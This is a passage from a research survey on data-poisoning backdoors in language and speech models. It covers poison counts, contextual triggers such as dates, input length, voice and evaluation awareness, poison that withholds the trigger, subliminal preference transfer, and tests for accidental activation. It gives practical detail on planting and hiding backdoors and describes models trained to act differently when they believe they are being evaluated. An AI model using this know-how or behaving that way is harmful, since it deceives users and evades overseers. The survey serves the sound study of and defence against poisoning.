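| Clean examples | Runs that planted the backdoor | Of these, runs with at most 2% accidental activation | Median accidental activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
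| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With 795 clean examples, the typical model added the command whatever the date, so it had no date trigger. Of the 63 successful runs, 27 used more poisoned than clean examples, and only 7 of those 27 models kept accidental activation to 2% or less, compared with 31 of the other 36. A selective date trigger therefore took roughly 1,000 poisoned examples and at least as many contrast examples, so about 2,000 or more in total.

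Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not. Their best evidence is that 750 examples failed even when they made up 49% of the training set. However, the success rate generally rose with the share. The backdoor worked in none of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison, 22 of the 48 runs with 25–35%, and 17 of the 20 runs with 55–65%, though the 35–45% group broke the pattern with 6 of 17. They also varied the clean data only fourfold and always trained for two passes, so a larger clean set gave the model more updates, which may have hidden some dilution. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues varied the clean data a hundredfold and are stronger evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant.

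The minimum is also uncertain because results varied widely with the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in their seed, had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%, although their final training losses were almost identical.

A dose of 750 to 1,000 examples is about ten times the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for a language switch on GPT-3.5-turbo. The year is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the payload in *SilentCall* is an exact command that has to appear next to a correct one. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the malicious command was also much harder to plant than gibberish. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that any condition the model can read from its context could replace the date, but they tested no other trigger, so their results don't include a comparison with a rare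 string using the same payload. They also tested only dates from the seven years in the training data, so their results don't show how such a model behaves in other years.

### Events after the training cutoff

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024) used a trigger that the model has to infer. According to Pallakonda and colleagues, the backdoors responded to news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for hidden triggers, includes a similar backdoored model. Its trigger is headlines from 2023, which stand in for the passage of time between training and deployment.

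Headlines rarely include the year they were written. A model could still recognize a headline as later than its training cutoff if the event is unfamiliar or contradicts its training data, as when the headline names a country's new prime minister. No single word marks a headline as later than the cutoff, so this trigger is less like a fixed string than a year in the system message is.

An attacker who plants this trigger by fine-tuning has to show the model some later headlines, and headlines from the same few months share names and running stories. The model could learn those names instead of the intended trigger and still do well on new headlines from the same period. Headlines from a much later period would be a better test because they share fewer names with the poisoned examples. Invented events and obscure local news from before the cutoff would test for accidental activation, since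 a model that had linked the payload to unfamiliar events in general would respond to both.

Under the counting model, we would expect this trigger to need few poisoned examples, because headlines from after the cutoff can't occur in the pretraining data. The number would then depend mostly on whether the language model already has some internal measure of how familiar an event is. If it doesn't, the poisoned examples also have to teach it to judge dates from content, which probably takes many varied headlines.

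The context can also be the model's own situation. *ContextBench* includes a model whose trigger is a system log indicating that the model is being audited. Such a log could include an explicit notice of the audit, which would again make the trigger close to a stated one.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) goes further by using the model's own belief that it is under evaluation as the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic documents about a fictional series of models that output a certain marker whenever they believe they are under evaluation. They wanted Qwen to learn to do the same. These documents are stated poison, like Hu and colleagues' technical documents, because they describe the behaviour in general terms. A later training stage taught the model not to mention when it suspected it was being evaluated.

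The corpus had 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens. The token count is close to the 100 million tokens of stated poison in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, and the document count is more than 600 times the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. The researchers describe the corpus as similar in size to one in earlier work, and a single large dose doesn't show the minimum that a very abstract trigger needs. A few thousand documents might have been enough.

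The error rate is also hard to define for this trigger. If the marker appears on an ordinary user's request, the model may have learned the rule badly, or it may have followed the rule but misclassified the request as a test. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of whether the model classified the request as a test.

### Length and turn number

Some contextual triggers do not depend on the words of the input. *MetaBackdoor* used input length as the trigger. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on 91.43% of inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 8.49 points. A clean model already chose the attacker's answer 25% of the time, because the payload was one of a few possible labels.

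The experiments also support the idea that a trigger needs few poisoned examples when the model already represents the condition. A simple classifier could recover an input's length from the early layers of a clean Gemma-3-4B, so the model represented length before any poisoning. The backdoor was meant to respond to inputs of 90 tokens or more. The researchers tested it by changing the position numbers that tell the model where each token is, without changing the text. With the original position numbers, the model gave the attacker's label on 24.2% of inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, which was how often that label was correct. Doubling the gaps between position numbers raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding the same amount to every position number changed nothing. The model had therefore learned to respond to the distance between tokens, which cannot be determined from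 any single word.

Long inputs are common in clean data, unlike dates after the cutoff. To measure the effect, the researchers added clean, correctly labeled examples that met the length condition. These are the competing examples in the counting model.

| Trigger | 20 competing examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact length | 96.88% | 96.68% | 78.12% |
| A range of lengths | 98.10% | 96.20% | 86.71% |
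| Any length above a threshold | 97.96% | 96.43% | 94.90% |

The competing examples had little effect until there were 100 of them, and then they weakened the narrowest trigger most. The researchers suggest that a broad condition lets the model combine evidence from many lengths and treat the conflicting examples as outliers. If that is right, a broader condition could need fewer poisoned examples than a narrower one when clean data contradict both equally often. Real data would usually contain more competing examples for the broader condition, though, because more ordinary inputs satisfy it.

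A trigger based on input length needed at most 90 poisoned examples, while one based on a stated year needed at least 750, even though the year is written in the prompt and the length isn't. The length result shows that a context can work as a trigger with about as few examples as the fixed strings in the fine-tuning experiments. The comparison doesn't show that inferred contexts are easier to learn, because the length task was choosing a label, which is much simpler than the year task of producing an exact command.

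In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) used the position in a conversation as the trigger, so that the payload appeared from the model's ninth reply onward. Averaged over four models, the payload appeared on 98.10% of the intended turns, and the models behaved normally on 99.96% of the others. The researchers planted this backdoor by altering the training code and left the stored data clean, so the experiment has no count of poisoned examples.

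### A voice as the trigger

The sound of a speaker's voice, which a transcript doesn't record, can also trigger a backdoor in a speech model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that transcribe speech or answer spoken requests. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. When she spoke, the model was meant to output a fixed phrase instead of the transcript, whatever she said.

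The researchers first trained the model on 28,539 audiobook clips by 251 readers to make it better at telling voices apart. They then fine-tuned it on 20 minutes of the target's voice with the payload as the transcript, mixed with 3,920 clean clips, about half of them from 16 other speakers. Only two of the 20 minutes were real recordings, and a voice-cloning program generated the rest. The attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, which gives them more power than someone who can only add examples to a dataset.

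The models were tested on real recordings of Judi Dench from sessions not used in training, and on other speakers. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Payload on the target's voice | Payload on other celebrities' voices | Payload on FLEURS, a separate set of clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
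| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

Whisper and Parakeet are dedicated transcription models, and the Qwen models are language models that accept audio. The last column suggests that tests can underestimate accidental activation when their recordings come from the same collection as the training data. The Qwen models looked fairly selective on the celebrity recordings, which came from the same collection as the target's voice and half of the contrast examples. On FLEURS, however, the payload appeared on a fifth to a quarter of the clips. New recordings are not always a problem, since the rate on another set of unfamiliar speech was only 4.3% for the smaller model and 0.2% for the larger one.

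Voices similar to the target's also caused accidental activations. For the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to the target's by a standard measure, Whisper-medium produced the payload on 2.8% of clips when the target was Judi Dench and 10.9% when it was Naomi Watts. With Michael Sheen as the target, there were almost no accidental activations. In the larger version of Whisper, all 22 accidental activations from speakers with Judi Dench's accent came from two people. An average rate can therefore hide a few people whose voices activate the backdoor. Similarity to the target's voice didn't fully explain which people did so.

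Krčo and colleagues conclude that two minutes of real speech are enough. Their experiments support this for real recordings, but the team did not search for the minimum dose and reports no run with less than two real minutes. On Whisper-medium, the success rate was 90.2% with two real minutes, 90.7% with four and 91.2% with six, with cloned speech bringing the total to 20 minutes each time. When they instead repeated the two real minutes to fill 20, success fell to 72.6%. The cloned speech probably helped because it covered more sentences, much as varied angry phrases helped in the fine-tuning experiments.

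The same recipe was less successful with the voices of four other actors, with average success rates between 49.9% and 67.7% on Whisper-medium. The amount of audio needed for a given success rate therefore evidently depends on the speaker. Results also varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 25 points for one actor.

The separate voice-recognition phase was unnecessary for the fixed phrase. With equal amounts of training, the success rate was 84.9% without the phase and 83.5% with it, though the phase reduced accidental activation from 2.5% to zero and kept transcription more accurate. In both cases, a simple classifier could identify the target speaker from the model's internal representations with about 98% accuracy. The phase mattered more for a harder payload, in which the model had to transcribe the target's words but reverse their meaning by adding or removing a negation.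 That payload succeeded 35.0% of the time with the phase and 12.6% without it.

These backdoors were also less durable than those in *Sleeper Agents*. Further fine-tuning on clean speech reduced the success rate on Whisper-medium to 2.3% or less, even when the clean data didn't include the target's voice. But on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, fine-tuning on one of the clean datasets lowered the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

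Krčo and colleagues didn't plant the same payload with a fixed sound or a spoken code word, the audio equivalent of a rare string. Their 20 minutes of audio therefore can't show whether a speaker trigger needs more poisoned data than a fixed sound trigger.

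## Poisons that never contain the trigger

In most of the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples contain the trigger or samples of it, so anyone who suspects a particular phrase can search the training data for it and find the poison. Attackers can avoid this with trigger-withheld poison, which never contains the phrase or condition that later activates the backdoor.

Poison that never contains the trigger can work in three ways. An attacker can compute examples that change the model's parameters in nearly the same way as examples with the trigger would. An attacker can also write examples of related cases and rely on the model to extend the pattern to the missing one. Finally, the data can shift the model's general preferences without naming the thing it comes to prefer. Depending on the method, an attack needs anywhere from a few dozen poisoned examples to a large share of the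 training set.

### Examples that train the model like the trigger would

Two quite different texts can move a model's parameters in a similar direction during training. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used this to turn a film title, "James Bond: No Time to Die", into a trigger without mentioning it in the poisoned examples. They started with negative sentences about the film, labelled as positive, and replaced the words of each sentence one by one until no part of the title was left. At each step they estimated how strongly training on the altered sentence would still push a model towards the positive label on texts containing the title.

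They mixed the finished sentences into 67,439 clean examples, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify sentiment, and tested it on 100 negative sentences containing the title. The model labelled every test sentence positive when trained with 50 poisoned examples that included the title, and 49% positive when trained with 50 that left it out. Accuracy on ordinary sentences never fell by more than 0.1 points in the sentiment experiments.

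They repeated the comparison with a German-English translation model, which they trained from scratch to turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee".

| Task | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Success with the phrase in the poison | Success with the phrase withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,439 | 50 | 100% | 49% |
| Translation | 160,239 | 150 | 100% | just over 40% |

For translation, poison containing the phrase worked every time with more than 30 examples, while 150 examples without the phrase, about five times as many, had less than half the effect. The translation test was also easier than the sentiment test in one respect, because the poison could contain the word "coffee", though not "iced" or "hot". The 150 examples included repeats of a smaller set.

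The goal of a third experiment was to make a dialogue model write negative comments after the words "Apple iPhone". With 150 poisoned examples that omitted the phrase, nearly 20% of its comments were negative. This behavior was hard to plant in any case, since even poisoned examples containing the phrase had no effect when there were fewer than about 50.

Withholding the phrase clearly weakened the attack at these doses. The results don't show how many examples without the phrase would be needed to match the original poison, because none of the attacks that withheld it reached a similar success rate.

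It is also unclear exactly why the method works. Wallace and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the poisoned sentences and the trigger sentences, and found that many poisoned sentences were further from the trigger sentences than ordinary training examples were. Similarity between the poisoned and trigger sentences therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The trigger was still a fixed string, since every test input contained the exact phrase. These experiments measure how many more poisoned examples an attacker needs when the trigger is hidden, not when it is abstract.

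### The same method in pretraining

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied a related method to pretraining so that a dataset's owner could check whether someone had trained a model on it. The trigger was a sequence of 256 random tokens and the payload was a response of one to ten random tokens. They searched for passages that would change the parameters in the same direction as training on the trigger and payload together, and added those passages to the training data. Neither the trigger nor the payload appeared in the training data as a sequence.

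They trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the first two on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion. For the main comparison, they poisoned 0.003% of the 360-million-parameter model's training tokens, or 150,000 tokens. These made up about 290 passages of 512 tokens, many of them duplicates. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained almost three times as many tokens. In a test with one secret sequence, the attack still had an effect when they poisoned 0.001% of the tokens.

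This is a very small dose for a trigger the model never saw, but the test was lenient. The attack succeeded on a response token if that token was among the model's most likely predictions, for example its top 20. A clean model would pass the top-20 test on a given token only 0.04% of the time, so the probability that it would pass on four out of four is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. In a test with four one-token responses, the 360-million-parameter model's result had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ of occurring without poisoning. This is very strong evidence that the poison had an effect, but a token can be in the top 20 and still rarely appear in what the model writes.

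Putting the trigger and payload directly into the corpus worked better than any other method, as Wallace and colleagues also found. A simpler way of hiding them, scattering individual pairs of trigger and payload tokens through random text, reached a probability of at most 10⁻⁴. The crafted passages therefore did more than make those tokens occur together.

The attack's success also depends on how well the attacker builds the poison, which the poison count doesn't measure. When Bouaziz and colleagues tested the smallest model with passages built using a model of the same size, the probability of the result arising by chance was 8 × 10⁻⁴. With passages built using the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it was 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the poison, but the largest model trained on twice as many tokens as the others, so the same poisoning rate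 would have given it twice as many poisoned tokens.

The attack is limited in practice because the attacker needs to know the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and because a standard quality filter flagged all of the poisoned passages.

Some later work suggests that leaving the trigger out of the poisoned examples need not mean using more of them. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, took 50 poisoned examples containing a semantic trigger, such as a person's name, and converted them into 50 examples without it. The two sets had comparable success rates in fine-tuning. The gap that Wallace and colleagues found with the same number of poisoned examples may therefore be due, at least in part, to how they built their examples. The trigger was again a name, so it is unclear whether the same holds for a topic that people express in many ways.

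### Extending a pattern to the missing case

An attacker doesn't need to compute anything if the model generalises from the poisoned examples to the trigger, as happened with the unseen file paths in Hu and colleagues' study and the unseen angry phrases in Dutta and colleagues'. *ToxScreen* also tests this, using a held-out name.

Poison with a single wording gives the model much less to generalise from. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a model that had learned to label inputs as benign when they began with a citation of one particular section of an internet standard. The researchers expected it to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, because that rule seemed easier to store than an exact sequence of eight tokens. Tests of 42 prefixes in ten categories, including citations of other standards and small changes to the original,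 contradicted this prediction and suggested that the model had learned a narrower rule. The contrast with the angry phrases suggests that variety in the poison matters more than how simple the general rule seems to a person. Researchers don't know in general when a backdoor will extend to unseen triggers, and *Lilith* (2026) makes the same point about image models.

In all of these cases, the missing trigger closely resembles the ones in the poison. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) goes further with what it calls an inductive backdoor, where neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the training data and the model infers both. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the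 goals of the killer Terminator in that film. The training data contained only good behaviour, and the link between 1984 and the killer came from what the model already knew.

This is the clearest example of poison that relies on a concept from pretraining. The poisoned examples only have to make the model treat itself as the Terminator, because its knowledge of the films already links the trigger to the payload. This makes a poison count hard to interpret for such triggers. An attacker could use this method only where the model already connects a suitable trigger with a suitable payload.

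Another experiment shows that this kind of generalisation is unreliable. Betley and colleagues trained models to speak as a particular American president in response to a numerical code. The codes looked random, but some of the digits gave the president's place in the historical order. The researchers left the codes for two presidents out of training and then tested the models on them. Some training runs produced the right president, while others did no better than chance, even though the runs differed only in their random seed. Adding more examples of the same kind may not help much if the result depends on whether a run happens to discover the rule. A success rate averaged over several seeds would also be misleading, because it would hide the difference between runs that found the rule and runs that missed it.

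The same paper reports that fine-tuning a model on 90 facts matching Adolf Hitler's biography led it to adopt his persona, although each fact is harmless and none identifies him. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number of examples to train a fixed-string trigger into GPT-3.5-turbo, but the two counts aren't comparable, because training on the facts gives the model an identity, while training on a fixed string makes it act when that string appears.

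The Hitler dataset never states its subject, but a reader could work it out from the facts together. *Phantom Transfer* tested this by telling another language model the dataset's purpose and asking it to flag suspicious examples, and the model flagged every example. The same kind of check flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the examples in the researchers' own poisoned datasets, which promoted subjects such as Catholicism.

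### A preference for something the data never mention

Those datasets came from a method based on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they are unrelated to the trait. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to love a subject and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They discarded every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it, and fine-tuned other models, the students, on the rest. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "what is your favourite religion?" and counted how often it named the subject.

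Across four subjects, four student models and two teachers, the students named the subject 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean answers. The rate varied widely by subject and student model. Trained on data from the same teacher, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan 84% of the time and Joseph Stalin 16%. Three other student models, each trained on 20,000 examples, named Reagan between 6% and 96% of the time and Catholicism between 12% and 40%.

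The basic attack has no trigger in the usual sense, since the preference should show up for any user who asks. It resembles the attack in which Zhang and colleagues planted product preferences during pretraining, except that their poison named the products.

Earlier work on subliminal learning found that the effect almost disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. Here it persisted across different models, so shared starting parameters can't explain it. The researchers suggest that models learn similar associations between subtle features of wording and particular subjects during pretraining. To support the idea of such a weak signal, they trained a classifier to tell the clean answers and the four poisoned sets apart. It was right on 30% to 40% of examples (the paper gives both figures), compared with 20% for guessing.

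More obvious poison did not always work better. The researchers also generated answers by pushing a model's internal activations towards the subject, without removing those that openly praised it. These answers had a weaker effect than the filtered ones. In most settings, the students named the subject or something related to it less than 20% of the time. The researchers say they find this confusing.

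Poisoned examples worked much better when their questions were open-ended. The researchers sorted the questions by how many reasonable answers they allowed, so a request for a story counted as open-ended and an arithmetic problem did not. In tests with Catholicism as the subject and Gemma-3 as the student, the student named Catholicism more than 50% of the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended questions. With the same number of poisoned answers to moderately open-ended questions, it did so less than 20% of the time. Open-ended questions presumably leave more room for the teacher's preference to affect its wording. Poisoned answers to closed questions still helped, since poisoned answers to open-ended questions worked better when mixed with them than when mixed with clean answers.

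Even with the same subject, teacher and student, 5,000 poisoned examples can have a strong or weak effect depending on the prompts. A comparison between this attack and a fixed-string backdoor at a given poison count would therefore depend heavily on which prompts the researchers used.

The researchers also trained Gemma-3 models of three sizes to prefer each of 30 public figures, using 10,000 examples of open-ended questions per figure. The table shows how much more often the models named the chosen figure than before fine-tuning. The averages and counts come from the published results for each figure.

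| Model size (parameters) | Average increase | Figures with an increase of at least 10 points | Increase for Marie Curie | Increase for Neil Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 7 points | 6 of 30 | 58 points | 0 points |
| 12 billion | 9 points | 6 of 30 | 38 points | 20 points |
| 27 billion | 14 points | 11 of 30 | 46 points | 54 points |

The average effect rises with model size, but several things weaken this evidence. The effect was close to zero for most figures at every size, and for some, like Marie Curie, the smallest model changed most. Models were somewhat more likely to adopt figures they already favoured. Each combination of figure and model had one training run and 50 test questions, so a single changed answer moves a result by 2 percentage points. All three models received the same dose, so the experiment can show whether larger models respond more strongly, but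 not how many examples each size needs.

### Does the poisoning rate matter more than the count?

Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, which seems to conflict with the tests on Catholicism. In those tests, 4,000 poisoned examples worked no better than 2,000 when poison made up 40% of both datasets. The researchers who ran the tests conclude that success depends on the percentage of poison, and they contrast this with Souly and colleagues' finding.

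The matching results on the two datasets don't establish this by themselves. If 2,000 examples were already enough for the full effect, 4,000 would give the same result, and the data would fit a constant count equally well. But clean examples weakened the attack, so the effect had not reached its maximum. The larger dataset also gave the model twice as many updates, and the attack still did no better.

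The counting model suggests that the two findings are compatible. In that model, *f* is the fraction of clean examples that compete with the poison, and it is zero when the trigger is a rare string. The poison that promotes Catholicism has no such string. Like the clean data, it consists of short answers to ordinary questions, so every clean example competes with it by showing a normal way to answer the same kind of question. This makes *f* close to 1, and the payload's share is then about equal to the poisoning rate.

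| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Payload share if no clean examples compete | Payload share if all clean examples compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 100% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 100% | 40% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

If this is right, an attacker trying to shift a general preference would need to control a large part of the data, and the attack would weaken as the developer added clean examples. Reaching a 40% share would mean adding about 173 million poisoned documents to the 260 million in the counting model's large corpus. This is only an extrapolation from datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples, but it shows how different the two rules are at pretraining scale.

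Other experiments fit the idea that a feature distinguishing the poison from clean data protects it from dilution. The secret prompt in the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues never appeared in their poison either, and poisoning 0.003% of the tokens was enough. This suggests that the attack on preferences depends on the poisoning rate for some reason other than the missing trigger. Two other attacks on attitudes, Yan and colleagues' slanted answers about Joe Biden and the computational propaganda in pretraining, also had an effect at low rates. Their poison named its subject, so only clean text about that subject could dilute it.

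Another possible explanation is that each poisoned answer about an ordinary question carries only a faint signal, which clean data might swamp even if the backdoor had a rare trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* may be such a case, since dilution could weaken its backdoor although the poison had a trigger. The tests on Catholicism can't separate the effect of a faint signal from that of a missing trigger, because the attack had both. They also used only one subject and one family of student models. With 50 test questions, a true rate of 50% could easily come out 7 points higher or lower, so the match between the two datasets is only approximate.

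### A passphrase the data only hint at

*Phantom Transfer* does include a version with a trigger. The teacher rewrote ordinary questions while instructed to love Ronald Reagan, and answered them while instructed to love Catholicism. Examples that referred to either were then removed. The student was meant to prefer Catholicism only when something in the question suggested Reagan. The training set contained 25,000 of these examples and 25,000 clean ones.

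The four student models answered questions about their favourite religion. Some questions had no added context, and others mentioned an unrelated topic (robotics or jazz), the United States or Reagan. All four models named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan or the United States than when it mentioned neither, and Reagan had the stronger effect. The students had therefore learned to respond to a name that the poison never contained, but half of the training data was poisoned, far more than the fixed-string backdoors needed.

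The trigger they learned was also broad. An attacker who wanted only mentions of Reagan to trigger the behavior would get accidental activations from mentions of the United States, which are much more common. The main comparison doesn't include a clean model asked the same questions, so some of the difference between contexts could come from the wording of the questions. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that mentions of Catholicism should have led to praise of Reagan, the attack worked much less well.

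This version could show whether having a trigger keeps the required number of poisoned examples constant as clean data grows. The hints of Reagan appear only in the poisoned half of the data, so in the counting model the clean examples should compete with the poison less than they do in the basic attack. Adding clean examples to a fixed 25,000 poisoned ones would test this, but the researchers used only one mixture. If success stayed the same as clean data grew, the missing trigger would explain why the basic attack depends on the poisoning rate. If success fell, the faint signal would be the better explanation.

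## Tests of accidental activation

Researchers usually check for accidental activation by running a backdoored model on ordinary prompts and counting how often the payload appears, but few ordinary prompts resemble the trigger. Suppose a backdoor meant for questions about gardening also responds to 5% of questions about farming, and 1 request in 100 is about farming. A test on 1,000 random requests would include about ten farming questions, and about 60% of the time none of them would activate the backdoor. A near-trigger test uses only inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it, so a test on 1,000 farming questions would produce about 50 activations.

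*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used the ordinary kind of test, with 5,000 general-purpose queries as prompts. The triggers were combinations of one to five words. Three backdoored models misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries when the trigger was one word and on 0.1% when it was five. The lower rate may mean only that longer combinations are rarer. General queries seldom contain four of the five words, so the models might still respond to most of a combination without this test showing it.

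*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests for accidental activation with prompts that resemble the trigger, graded by how much of it they keep. The trigger is any description of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. Some test prompts leave out the cat or the action, some leave out two or three parts of the scene, and others change one part, such as replacing the cat with a dog.

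### The false triggered rate

Researchers have known since at least 2021 that ordinary prompts can activate backdoors by accident. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added a trigger sentence to 10% of the reviews outside the attacker's target class, in which the writer describes watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. The backdoored model classified 93.41% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 93.46% for a clean model, and the full trigger sentence had a success rate of 96.0%.

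The researchers then inserted only parts of the sentence. A version mentioning the friends activated the backdoor 94.4% of the time, one mentioning the weekend 92.7%, and one mentioning the nearby cinema 39.6%. A clean model gave the attacker's label to only 6% to 7% of the same texts. People often write such phrases in film reviews, so honest reviewers would have activated the backdoor regularly, even though clean accuracy had hardly changed.

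To measure this, Yang and colleagues introduced the false triggered rate. For a phrase that isn't the trigger, this is the attack success rate after inserting the phrase into every test text outside the target class. A trigger's overall rate is the average over the parts of it that people would plausibly write. Yang and colleagues inserted the phrases because few test texts may already contain them, and because they wanted to test every phrase on the same texts.

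The average depends a lot on which phrases the researchers choose. Yang and colleagues used five phrases for each trigger. On Amazon product reviews, the average was 55%, but the rates for individual phrases ranged from 6.8% to 99.9%.

They also showed that contrast examples could lower the rate. They used three words from each sentence together as the trigger, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", instead of the whole sentence. The contrast examples contained only two of the three words and kept their correct labels. They had to include both positive and negative texts, or the model could have learned the pair of words as a new trigger for one label. The attack required control over training, because the researchers updated only the model's representations of the trigger words.

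| Dataset | Whole sentence, success | Whole sentence, false triggered rate | Three words with contrast examples, success | Three words with contrast examples, false triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 96.0% | 63.9% | 95.7% | 8.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.5% | 55.2% | 100.0% | 4.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.5% | 72.0% | 97.2% | 5.5% |
| Twitter, abusive posts | 100.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 8.9% |
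| Jigsaw, abusive comments | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 10.3% |

The contrast examples barely reduced the attack's success rate. On the film reviews, most of the remaining 8.4% is probably ordinary error, since the clean model mislabelled about 6% of such texts.

The false triggered rate covers only parts of the trigger, so it doesn't count ordinary text that happens to contain the whole trigger. Sentences containing all three words activated the backdoor about 96% of the time, so a genuine review that mentioned friends, the cinema and the weekend would usually activate it.

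After further training on clean data, the sentence trigger was still imprecise, with false triggered rates between 49% and 88%, whereas in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean text quickly stopped the model from responding to lookalike triggers. The three-word trigger stayed precise, but in one of three cases its success rate fell to 40.2%, while the whole sentence's stayed at 96.0%. A more precise trigger may therefore be less durable, although the two attacks also trained different parts of the model.

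### Parts of a fixed string

Fixed strings can also be imprecise triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) fine-tuned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters to repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Half of the 2,600 training examples contained the tag and the phrase.

In the ordinary test, 34 of the 39 models never produced the payload without the tag. The test had only 57 prompts without the tag, so a model that misfired on 5% of ordinary prompts would still show no misfires about one time in twenty.

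The researchers then added partial triggers, made of randomly drawn tokens from the tag, to new prompts. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more of the tag's five tokens often activated it. Partial triggers had less effect on Phi-4-mini than on the other two models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

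In the Gemma model, the vertical bar that opens and closes the tag was enough to activate the backdoor. Vertical bars are common in tables and code, so ordinary users type part of this supposedly rare string. Other models responded to phrases similar in meaning to the tag. Microsoft, where the team works, describes backdoors as surprisingly tolerant of partial or corrupted triggers.

Some models learn a string more exactly. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a three-word phrase had a success rate of 99.2%, while one word from it reached only 20.9%. Keeping more of the words raised the rate. Similarly, in the "James Bond" experiments, "James" alone had only part of the effect of the full name.

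Researchers can also mistake a model's general readiness to comply with harmful requests for a broad trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models gave harmful answers after substitute trigger words as well as after the original ones. The models may have learned a broad trigger, or poisoning may have made them so ready to comply that almost any added word would work. A test with random words is needed to tell the two apart.

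### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* includes such a test. The benchmark, built to study whether a defender can find a hidden trigger, has about 800 backdoored versions of six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Besides the triggers based on Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang and the year, it includes the single token "pls" and a trigger that is simply a person, with no added phrase.

Poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data for most of the models, and 1% or 5% for some. The rest of the data were contrast examples and ordinary instructions.

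The table shows how often each payload appeared with the trigger and, after the slash, without it. All figures are percentages.

| Payload | 1B (Llama) | 4B (Qwen) | 7B (OLMo) | 8B (Llama) | 12B (Gemma) | 70B (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
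| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Criticising one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Success doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The negative tone failed in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, and the safe label failed in the 8-billion-parameter model. The models come from four families, so size isn't the only difference between them. Each figure is for the strongest backdoor with that model and payload, so the table doesn't show which triggers worked best. The last row is the exception, because only the person trigger had that payload.

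The researchers also added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts, in the position where the trigger would go. On a backdoored Qwen3-4B classifier, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe. The table lists a rate of only 1% for this model and payload when the prompt has no trigger. The two figures may come from different versions of the model, since the table includes only the strongest backdoor. Still, the random tokens probably worked because the contrast examples were the same prompts with nothing added, so a model could fit all of the training data by responding to any extra token.

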